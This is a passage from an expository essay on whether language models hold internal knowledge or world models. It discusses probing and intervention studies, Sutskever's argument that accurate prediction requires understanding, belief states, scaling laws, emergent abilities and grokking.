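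Similar results hold for larger models that generate text. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights. In each, a single direction in the internal activity controlled agreement. Removing it made agreement worse, and reversing it swapped singular and plural throughout the text the models wrote.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) made a small model produce singular verbs after plural subjects by removing the internal features that marked the nouns as plural. Features for singular nouns had less effect, which suggests that the model treats singular as the default. Some of the plural features had no effect on the verb, but a probe could detect them as easily as the ones that did.

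Interventions can also mislead, because they may change more than the property they target. Harding imagines erasing grammatical number from BERT's activity for "The man with the children waves at us", after which BERT rates "wave" and "waves" as about equally likely. This seems to confirm that BERT was using number, but the erasure may also have scrambled its information about which words belong together. Researchers therefore need to use further probes to check that everything else stayed the same. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) runs a similar check on interventions for subject-verb agreement, testing whether they change the subject's number without changing the number of another noun just before the verb.

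An intervention that has no effect is also inconclusive, because a network may hold the same fact in two places and still use one copy when the other is removed. Hao and Linzen (2023) found that BERT's middle layers spread information about grammatical number over several positions, particularly when a sentence contains more than one clue to it.

### Tracing mistakes to a wrong value

If a state represents grammatical number, some of the model's mistakes should result from that state having the wrong value. Suppose the model puts a plural verb after a singular subject. The probe should then classify the internal activity as plural, and shifting the activity to singular should correct the verb. Millière and Buckner count such a result as evidence of misrepresentation only alongside a theory of what the state is for, because the experiment alone can't show what would make the state correct.

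Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already tried this on an older kind of network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. In sentences the network got wrong, probes were less accurate from the subject onwards, and they fell below chance after an intervening noun of the opposite number. The researchers then shifted the network's memory slightly towards the correct number just after it read the subject.

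The network's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, which is only three more correct answers on a test of 41 sentences. Accuracy on 369 nonsense variants also rose, from 70.7% to 75.6%. These gains suggest that wrong internal values had caused some of the network's mistakes. The network had not become better at grammar, because the researchers supplied the right answer.

The three adders would make different mistakes too:

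| | Table program | Heuristic program | Carrying program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 + 58 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 347 + 285 | no answer | 652 | 632 |
| Intervention during 37 + 58 | changing the stored answer affects only this sum | changing the last digit to 6 gives 96 | erasing the carry gives 85 |
| Typical mistake | a misprint that spoils one sum | right last digit, wrong tens in a longer sum | ten too low after losing a carry from the units |

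### From single facts to world models

A world model represents more than a single fact, unlike a stored carry or a state that records whether a subject is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner define a world model, in a minimal sense, as a representation that preserves the structure of a domain and affects behaviour. The relations between the internal states have to match the relations between the things they represent, and the system's success has to depend on that match. In the carrying program, the order of the columns matches the order of units, tens and hundreds, and the program would fail if someone shuffled the columns.

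A prediction uses internal knowledge only if the system relies on the match between its internal structure and the subject. Suppose someone arranges the table program's answers in a grid, with the first number down the side and the second along the top. Each step to the right increases the answer by one, so the grid mirrors arithmetic. But the program finds answers by matching text and would work just as well with the entries in random order.

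A stronger standard is global coherence, which requires the model to respect the constraints of the whole domain. The heuristic program arguably has a world model in the minimal sense, because its estimates follow the order of the sizes they represent and it relies on them. But on longer sums it gives 347 + 274 = 601 and 347 + 276 = 653, so adding 2 to one of the numbers adds 52 to the answer. Millière and Buckner report a similar lack of global coherence in a network trained on the board game Othello, which seems to track the board using many local and sometimes conflicting rules.

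Under the most demanding standard, the system must be able to run its model "offline", apart from the situation in front of it, to plan or to answer "what if" questions. The carrying program can't do this. It only adds two given numbers, so it can't find what to add to 58 to get 95. A larger program could use the carrying program to try 30, then 40, then the numbers in between, without printing any of the attempts.

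In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal value and observes the effect. A system that plans has to change the value itself, work out the consequences and keep them separate from its record of the actual situation. Some researchers use the word "representation" only for states that a system can use in this way, and by that standard none of the three adders represents anything. The agreement experiments provide no evidence of this ability, because a model can choose a verb without considering any subject other than the one in the sentence.

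## The argument that accurate prediction requires knowledge

In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the best-known case that predicting text well requires knowledge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked him whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever replied that a model can predict well only if it understands "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He agreed that next-token prediction is statistics, but said that the statistics come from people with thoughts, feelings and ideas. He argued that a model can compress those statistics only by working out what it is about people that produces them.

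He gave an example the same month in a talk with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, which Thompson (2023) transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and a trail of clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that as a model gets better at predicting words like that one, it must be understanding the text better.

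Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of their book. They imagine a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks silently before answering. They argue that to predict the answer, a model has to predict the silent thinking, and so has to apply what the professor knows about physics. They conclude that a model that can predict an answer that has never appeared anywhere before must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

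Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe Sutskever's intuition as natural but not formal. Written out as premises, it is roughly this:

1. What people write depends on the world and on what they think, so text contains patterns that come from both.
2. A model predicts text as well as possible only if its predictions reflect every pattern that affects the next token.
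3. A model's predictions can reflect those patterns only if the model represents whatever produced them.
4. Training brings real models close enough to the best possible prediction for this to apply to them.
5. Representing what produced the text amounts to understanding it.

Text clearly contains patterns that come from the world. In the talk with Huang, Sutskever gave the example of colour. Language models trained only on text rate red as more similar to orange than to blue, even though they have never received any light. He thinks information about the visible world leaks into text slowly, but that trillions of words make up for this. The last premise depends on what "understanding" means. The three premises between the first and the last are about prediction, and mathematics can settle one of them.

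### What the lowest possible loss requires

Suppose that in some context the true probability of each possible next token x is P(x), and the model gives it Q(x). The model's expected loss in that context is

expected loss = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the next token, the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. D(P‖Q) is the divergence, Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)], which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical.

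In the earlier example, one text in ten ended Hamlet's line with "bee". A model that gave "be" a probability of 0.99 and "bee" a probability of 0.01 had an average loss of 0.47. Of that, 0.33 is entropy, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and 0.14 is divergence.

A model's average loss is this sum averaged over all contexts, weighted by how often each one occurs. It reaches its minimum only if the divergence is zero in every context that can occur. The best possible predictions therefore reflect every pattern that affects the next token, including the clues in the novel and the professor's physics.

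The result is only about outputs. Any mechanism that produces the right probabilities reaches the same minimum, whatever happens inside it. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gets one step further in by splitting the divergence into two parts:

excess loss = information missing from the internal state + error in using that state

The internal state here is the vector from which the model computes its final probabilities. To reach the minimum loss, this vector must contain all the information in the context that bears on the next token. But the correct probabilities alone would meet that requirement, so the result doesn't guarantee that the vector also represents a murderer or a theory of physics.

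### A ball, two boxes and 20 possible swaps

A small example shows what would have to be added. Imagine a training text made up of logs about a ball and two boxes. Every log starts with the ball in the left box. Each of the next 20 lines is "swap" if someone moved the ball to the other box, or "wait" if no one did. A coin toss decided each line. The last line is "The ball is in the left box" or "The ball is in the right box".

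The coin tosses are unpredictable, but they determine the last line. The ball is on the left after an even number of swaps and on the right after an odd number. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit for guessing evenly between "left" and "right" and zero for a perfect prediction.

One way to predict the last line is to store every log in a table. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible logs, and a complete table has a loss of zero, but filling it takes a lot of data. After a million random logs, many of them repeats, the table would contain only about 61% of the possible logs. If it gave each possible last line equal probability for the rest, its average loss on a newly drawn log would be 0.39 bits.

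A predictor that uses only the recent context does much worse. Even if it uses 19 of the 20 lines, the missing line is as likely to be a swap as a wait, and a swap would reverse the answer, so its loss stays at 1 bit no matter how many logs it trains on.

The third method stores one bit, which starts at "left" and flips at every "swap". This is knowledge-based prediction in the sense defined earlier, because the bit carries information about where the ball is, the prediction depends on the bit, and a missed swap would make the bit wrong.

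| Predictor | What it stores | Loss on the last line after 20 lines | After 21 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | 1,048,576 logs | 0 bits | 1 bit, because it has no matching entry |
| Last 19 lines only | counts for recent lines | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Tracked position | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The complete table and the tracked bit both reach the minimum, so perfect prediction does not logically require representing what produced the text. The premise that it does is much more plausible when there are too many possible texts to store and the model has to predict new ones. This is the case for ordinary language, because even a corpus of trillions of tokens contains only a tiny fraction of plausible sentences.

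The example is also unusually favorable to Sutskever's argument, because a heuristic that ignores even one line is useless. Heuristics can help with most text, including his own example of a detective novel. If there are ten equally likely suspects, a model that guesses gives the culprit's name a probability of 0.1 and has a loss of 2.30. Suppose it learns that authors often pick a helpful character who appeared early and seemed to have an alibi, and this raises the probability to 0.4. Its loss falls to 0.92 without any reasoning about the clues. A model that followed the clues and reached 0.95 would have a loss of 0.05.

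So a model can get better at predicting the culprit's name by learning the author's habits, without solving the crime. It has still learned something about what produced the text, because the author made up the story. The phrase "the process that produced the text" is vague enough to cover this kind of knowledge as well as knowledge of motives and alibis.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid part of this problem by assuming that the professor's answer is new and that the model predicts it. If that happened regularly, some part of the model would have to work out the physics. But most words in such an answer depend on grammar, the professor's way of talking and the subject's vocabulary. A model could have a low loss on the transcript and still get the few words that depend on the physics wrong.

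### Prediction as compression

Sutskever often puts the argument in terms of compression. He told Huang that a model which compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it".

The better a model predicts a text, the smaller the file it can compress that text into. A method called arithmetic coding compresses the text using the model's probabilities, with about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes about 3 bits. The length of the whole file is therefore almost exactly the model's total loss on the text, measured in bits.

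A true measure of compression includes the size of the program that unpacks the file. The fixed wording in the ball logs adds no bits, so a compressor that guesses the last line needs 21 bits per log, or 210,000 bits for 10,000 logs. Storing the 10,000 answers in the program would shorten the file by 10,000 bits but lengthen the program by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. A program that works out the answers by tracking the ball reduces the total to 200,000 bits plus its own length, perhaps a few hundred bits.

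Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction makes this preference for short programs precise. As Chedid explains, Solomonoff's ideal predictor averages the predictions of all the programs that could have produced the text so far, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. No computer can carry out this calculation, but if the text comes from any source with computable probabilities, the ideal predictor's total excess loss never exceeds a fixed number of bits, however long the text is.

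Pretraining is a much looser form of compression. It reduces the loss of a network of fixed size, and that loss doesn't count the information stored in the network's weights. By the estimate given earlier, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits, enough for nearly 28,000 complete tables of ball logs. It couldn't store its whole training text, so it has to find general patterns somewhere, but we can't infer from this whether it has found the pattern in any particular subject or just memorised many cases.

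Sutskever also had in mind a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive or negative, though nobody had trained it to judge sentiment. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* attributes this to how useful a reviewer's mood is for predicting what comes next. This is good evidence that prediction can lead a network to represent a hidden cause of the text. But sentiment is a favourable case, because a reviewer's mood affects words throughout the review.

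### Histories with different futures

The ball's position doesn't help to predict the next line of the log until the end, because every earlier line is a coin toss wherever the ball is. But a predictor that keeps only a running summary can't recover the position later, so it must track the ball from the start. In general, such a predictor must distinguish any two histories that could lead to different futures, even if they give the same probabilities for the next token.

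Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a source that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A reader starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After "01", the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", they are also equally likely, but for a different reason. Either the 0 was the random digit and another 0 comes next, or the 1 was the random digit and another 1 comes next.

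Suppose the third digit is 0 in both cases. The reader who has seen "010" can be certain that the fourth digit is 0, and the reader who has seen "100" can be certain that it is 1. If they had kept only their identical forecasts for the third digit, they couldn't have predicted the fourth.

What these readers need is a belief state. In Shai and colleagues' account, this is a probability for each hidden state that the source might be in, which the reader updates after every token. After "01" it gives probability 1 to "a random digit is next". After "10" it gives probability ½ each to "the 0 is next" and "the 1 is next". Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, use a broader definition that doesn't mention hidden states. A belief state is any summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does:

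P(all future tokens | summary) = P(all future tokens | full history)

For the ball logs, the number of lines so far and the ball's current position are enough.

This sets a lower limit on what a predictor with a running summary has to distinguish, but the predictor may still treat histories with the same future differently. The table of ball logs, for example, has zero loss even though it has 524,288 separate entries that all end with the ball on the left. Researchers have used games and street maps to test whether trained models treat such histories alike.

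Shai and colleagues tested whether small transformers have belief states. They generated text from simple artificial sources, so they could calculate the correct belief state after every sequence. One source had three hidden states and a vocabulary of three letters. Its belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next letter, then looked for a linear map from its 64-number internal vectors to the correct belief states. The mapped vectors reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the map put every point in the middle of the triangle, so the method does not produce a fractal from just any data.

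A second source produced digits in groups of three. The first two were random, and the third was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched the distances between next-digit forecasts much less well (0.31). If the network had kept only what it needed to predict the next digit, its internal activity would have been similar for all belief states that share a forecast. The information about belief states was spread across the layers, with no single layer holding all of it.

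So these networks did learn more than they needed to predict the next token. However, the sources had only three to five hidden states. The linear map is also only a probe, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses this information to update its beliefs.

### Rereading instead of remembering

A network with a fixed-size running memory, like the older kind that reads one word at a time, needs a belief state to reach the lowest possible loss. Shai and colleagues cite a proof of this, but add that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". For each prediction, a transformer can use all the earlier tokens in its context. It can process 20 lines without tracking the ball, then use attention to count the swaps at the last line.

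Teoh and colleagues regard this as a weakness of next-token training. Because a transformer can look back at earlier text, it doesn't have to compress that text into a summary with consistent rules for updating it, and they argue that it often learns shortcuts that fail on new cases. They therefore add a training task in which a small second network predicts the transformer's next internal state from only its current internal state and the next token. They prove that if both this prediction and the transformer's next-token prediction are always perfect, the transformer's internal state must be a belief state. The extra task also improved reasoning and planning in their experiments, which suggests that next-token training alone had failed to teach the model something useful.

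This weakens Sutskever's argument less than it may seem to. A transformer that counts swaps at the end still has to work out where the ball is, so it may well represent the position at that moment. It doesn't need to keep a continuous record, so a researcher who looked for the ball's position halfway through the log might find nothing, even though the model would go on to answer correctly.

### What an agent with goals must contain

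There is a proof that certain capable systems must contain a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove it for agents that choose actions to reach goals, under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities that govern what happens next don't change over time.
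- The agent has at least two actions available, and it always chooses the same action given the same history and goal.
- Its goals can be chains of up to n steps (n is at least 2), with alternatives, such as "fix the machine step by step, or find an engineer".
- On every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

By a "world model" they mean a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can calculate such estimates, with an error of at most

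√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. The agent chooses between two goals. It can turn left and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or turn right and then have it open more than k times. If k is 10 and the door usually opens, a competent agent turns right. If k is 95, it turns left. We vary k to find where the agent switches. If it switches at around 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

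An agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle chains of 101 steps must reveal a probability of 0.7 to within 0.068. With chains of 401 steps, the error in that probability is at most 0.034. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the bound for 101 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so the agent could be this competent and still treat the door as permanently locked.

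Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perfectly achieve goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action, without revealing anything about these probabilities. An agent needs a world model only for goals that take more than one step.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, and that this does not justify any claim about how the agent uses the model or what it knows. The proof covers any agent that meets the conditions, whatever its design, including an enormous table, similar to Block's conversation machine, that lists the right action for every goal and history. Such a table "contains" a world model in the sense that an outsider could work one out from it. This is weaker than the sense relevant here, in which an internal state represents something and the system relies on it.

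A base language model isn't this kind of agent, because it predicts text and isn't given goals to reach. If we treated text as the environment, the theorem would add nothing, since a next-token predictor already assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the conditions. The result still holds, with a larger error, if the agent chooses its actions partly at random, provided δ is below ½. It also holds if the agent can't tell which state it is in, even when it receives the same observation in every state, because the goals still concern the true states. To choose the better bet about the door, the agent has to know how often the door opens, even if it will never find out whether it won.

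Cifuentes points out that an agent can perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world if its goals concern only what it observes. Pretraining is much closer to this situation, because the loss compares the model's predictions with the text and never with the facts. Reinforcement learning can be closer to the original theorem. For example, when a model earns a reward only if its program runs, its goal concerns the state of a computer.

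### Only what affects the text

If the ball logs stopped after the 20th line, a model could reach the lowest possible loss without tracking the ball. It also would not need to represent the ball's colour or weight unless somebody wrote about them. Sutskever told Huang that text is "a projection of the world", and a projection leaves things out. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours representations of the world only to the extent that they help predict what people write.

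Teoh and colleagues mention a predictor of this sort, Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens. It accurately predicted where the planets would appear in the sky but was badly wrong about what produced those positions. For example, it implied that the Moon was twice as close at some times as at others. A record of positions alone could not expose this mistake, but new observations of the Moon's apparent size could, because a Moon at half the distance would look twice as wide.

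The people who write the text can also be wrong. Suppose the writers of the logs put down the wrong box one time in ten, at random. The best predictor then assigns the true position a probability of 0.9, so it still has to track the ball, and its loss can't fall below 0.47 bits. But if all the writers lose count after ten swaps and make the same mistake, the best predictor will predict that mistake. It then has to track what the writers believe, and it needs the ball's true position only if that helps it work out their beliefs.

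The log also doesn't establish that the tracked bit is about a ball, because the same bit would work equally well for logs about a lamp that someone switches on and off. Low loss can require an internal state with the right structure, but the structure alone doesn't determine what the state stands for.

### Low average loss and rare cases

All the results so far concern the best possible predictions, which no real model makes. The argument's weakest premise is therefore that training brings models close enough to those predictions for the results to apply.

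Average loss is a crude measure of closeness, because patterns that matter only occasionally barely affect it. Suppose one ball log turns up in every million tokens of training text. If a model can only guess the last line, giving the right answer a probability of one half, its loss on one token rises by 0.69 (1 bit, in the natural logarithms used for loss). Its average loss rises by only 0.0000007, while GPT-J's average loss on new documents was 1.87. Failing to work out the culprit in a detective novel also has little effect. If a model guesses among ten suspects in a novel of 130,000 tokens, its loss rises by 2.3 on one token, or 0.00002 per token across the novel.

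If a model's average loss is ε above the minimum, and a fraction f of all tokens occur in contexts of a certain kind, then its average excess loss in those contexts is at most ε/f. An ε of 0.01 would be extremely good. With that ε, if the contexts account for a tenth of all tokens, the bound is 0.1, so where only one token is correct the model must typically give it a probability of about 0.9 or more. If they account for one token in a thousand, the bound is 10, and the model could give the correct token a probability of 1 in 22,000 every time and still have an average loss only 0.01 above the minimum.

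This explains why low loss is much better evidence for knowledge of grammar, or of the mood of a review, than for knowledge of an obscure subject. Models may still succeed on obscure subjects, because a method learned from common cases may work on rare ones, and larger models tend to have lower losses, which leaves less room for error. But the argument from prediction doesn't establish that they will.

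Some patterns also take more computation than a model can do in the time available. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A writer can multiply 89 by 97 and then write "8,633 = 89 × 97", but a model that sees only "8,633 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is infeasible when the primes are large enough. A model also has to predict each word of a carefully drafted essay with one pass through its layers, although the writer may have spent hours on the essay.

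Yudkowsky uses these examples to argue that training keeps rewarding improvement even after a model becomes as capable as the people who wrote the text. That seems correct. But the same examples show that a loss function can reward an ability that no model ever acquires. In the discussion under the post, one reader agreed that the minimum of a loss function reveals little about the loss a particular system will reach, but defended Yudkowsky's argument as a claim only about what training rewards.

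Sutskever himself has since pointed out models' shortcomings. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that one out, the model brings back the first.

Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He also observed that a 15-year-old has encountered a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply" and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make.

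These were his impressions of 2025 models, and he partly blamed post-training. He suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, and that companies choose training tasks with published tests in mind. He kept his earlier view of pretraining data, again describing it as the world that people project onto text. But he said it is very hard to work out how a model relies on that data, and wondered whether some mistakes occur where the data happens to offer less support. A low average loss is the weakest guarantee of accurate prediction in those cases.

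## How abilities appear as training data and models grow

No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, but developers can forecast fairly well how close a training run will get. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula to their final losses:

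L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E estimates the loss of an ideal predictor, which is the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from having only N weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers call a formula like this a scaling law.

The original constants for this formula were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

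L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2,085/D^0.3658

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models took about the same computing power to train, so they make a good comparison. I added a smaller model for scale. The figures are rounded, so the rows may not add up exactly.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |
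| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Chinchilla was a quarter as large but performed better after training on more than four times as much text. Each doubling of the text removes about 22% of the data term, the part of the loss due to limited training text, so halving that term takes nearly seven times as much text.

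### Why the formula doesn't predict abilities

This formula gives Chinchilla a loss only about 1% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. We could not have predicted that gain from the formula, because average loss barely reflects rare cases and the formula has no term for any particular subject.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that test scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose before falling, or showed no clear trend. Which of two training datasets came out ahead could also change when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

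*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of large runs less accurately the further those runs are from the ones used to fit it.

Loss is informative about test performance when models are trained on the same text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on one collection of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, whether they had reached that loss through more weights or more text, though the relation between loss and score has to be measured separately for each test.

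### GPT-3 and the jumps

The idea that scale produces new abilities took hold with GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They gave the model a few solved examples followed by a new problem and let it continue the text, without changing its weights. This method, called few-shot prompting, worked for translation, trivia and arithmetic, although nobody had trained GPT-3 separately for any of them.

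The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, correctly answered 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the test problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that wrong answers often left out a carry, the typical mistake of a program that adds column by column.

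So GPT-3 wasn't looking up whole sums. But it didn't have a reliable column method either. If it had made independent slips at the same rate in every column, 80% on three digits would imply about 69% on five digits, and it actually scored around 10%. (The way tokens cut up longer numbers may have made these harder.)

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases where small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, three-digit arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion weights, and four- and five-digit arithmetic only at 175 billion.

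When a language model fails at a task, that doesn't necessarily mean its design or training objective is at fault. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and the same kind of objective, later managed the task at 540 billion weights.

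### Are the jumps real?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as right only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(whole answer right) = p^5

As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. This can look like an ability appearing suddenly on a graph where each step to the right multiplies the model's size by ten.

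"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps became steady improvement when answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens rather than as simply right or wrong. With many more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. A small test can miss this, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on 100 problems. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

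Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still flat. But they thought the scoring method was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the answer was a single choice and errors couldn't compound.

Later work supports the idea of sudden jumps in ability on some tasks. Du and colleagues found that scores on MMLU and on school word problems stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The probability that models gave to the correct MMLU answer followed the same pattern, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, similarly concludes that the choice of measure explains some jumps, but that others show up in continuous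 measures and in internal activity within a single training run.

I think *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful explanation of the remaining cases. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained small networks hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the digits reversed and labelled to make the task easier, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

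At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The proportion that could rose gradually as the networks got larger. Anyone who trained only one network of each size might see a sudden jump in ability when the odds of success had changed only a little. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss. Networks with only one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, even when they were perfect on the lengths they were trained on.

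Zhao and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They reset part of the smallest model 80 times and continued training each copy on news articles mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly every copy scored close to zero. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and with more than 20%, they all scored at about chance level or better. The groups differed mostly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A jump in MMLU scores may therefore have little to do with knowledge of subjects such as history or medicine.

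How smoothly a network improves is poor evidence about its internal knowledge. Accuracy would rise smoothly if the network steadily filled in a table of sums, and would jump if it suddenly got a carrying method to work. Lengthening the numbers, as Zhao and colleagues did, is more informative because it distinguishes networks that perform identically on familiar sums.

### From stored answers to a rule

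Researchers have seen some small networks switch from memorised answers to a general method, a change called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it by forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had already memorised its training examples and seemed to be learning nothing else, but when someone next checked, it could also solve new ones.

The best-understood case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, few enough for a network to memorise. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them. After about 1,400 passes through the data, it had memorised these pairs but still failed on the rest. After roughly 10,000 more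 passes, it also got almost all of the rest right.

They then worked out how. The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. For every possible answer c, it computes a score close to

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over a few values of k. When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1, the highest value it can have. With a single k, some wrong answer would score 0.998, which is uncomfortably close. The network used five, so a wrong answer that does well on one circle does badly on another. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five components, performance collapsed, and when they removed everything else, it improved.

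The network began building this method soon after it finished memorising, long before its scores on new sums improved. Those scores jumped as the memorised answers faded. So a network's behaviour can change suddenly even when the mechanism behind it developed gradually.

Whether a network switches from storing answers to using a rule depends on the amount of training data. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) note that these training runs penalise large weights. Storing answers requires larger weights with every extra example, while a rule requires weights of the same size however many examples it covers. The penalty therefore favours storing answers when there are few examples and the rule when there are enough. The researchers correctly predicted that a network that had already found the rule would lose it if they continued training it on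 too few examples.

I find this the clearest evidence that learning to predict can produce either something like a lookup table or something like a method. The network, task and objective are the same, and the number of examples determines which one the network learns.

It's less clear how far this applies to large language models. Grokking networks see the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas language models mostly see new text throughout pretraining. Du and colleagues suggest that a large model might fully fit some patterns, such as addition, while it is still far from fitting its training text as a whole. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the Pythia models, a family built for studying training, memorisation and generalisation appear at about the same time, early in pretraining. There is no reason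 to expect a single moment when a large model stops memorising and starts to understand.

Heuristics can also come before a general method. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to give the value of one variable in short programs such as "a = 3, b = a, c = 7, d = b". To find d, the model has to follow the chain from d to b to a and ignore c. The chains had up to four steps, and every program also contained irrelevant chains.

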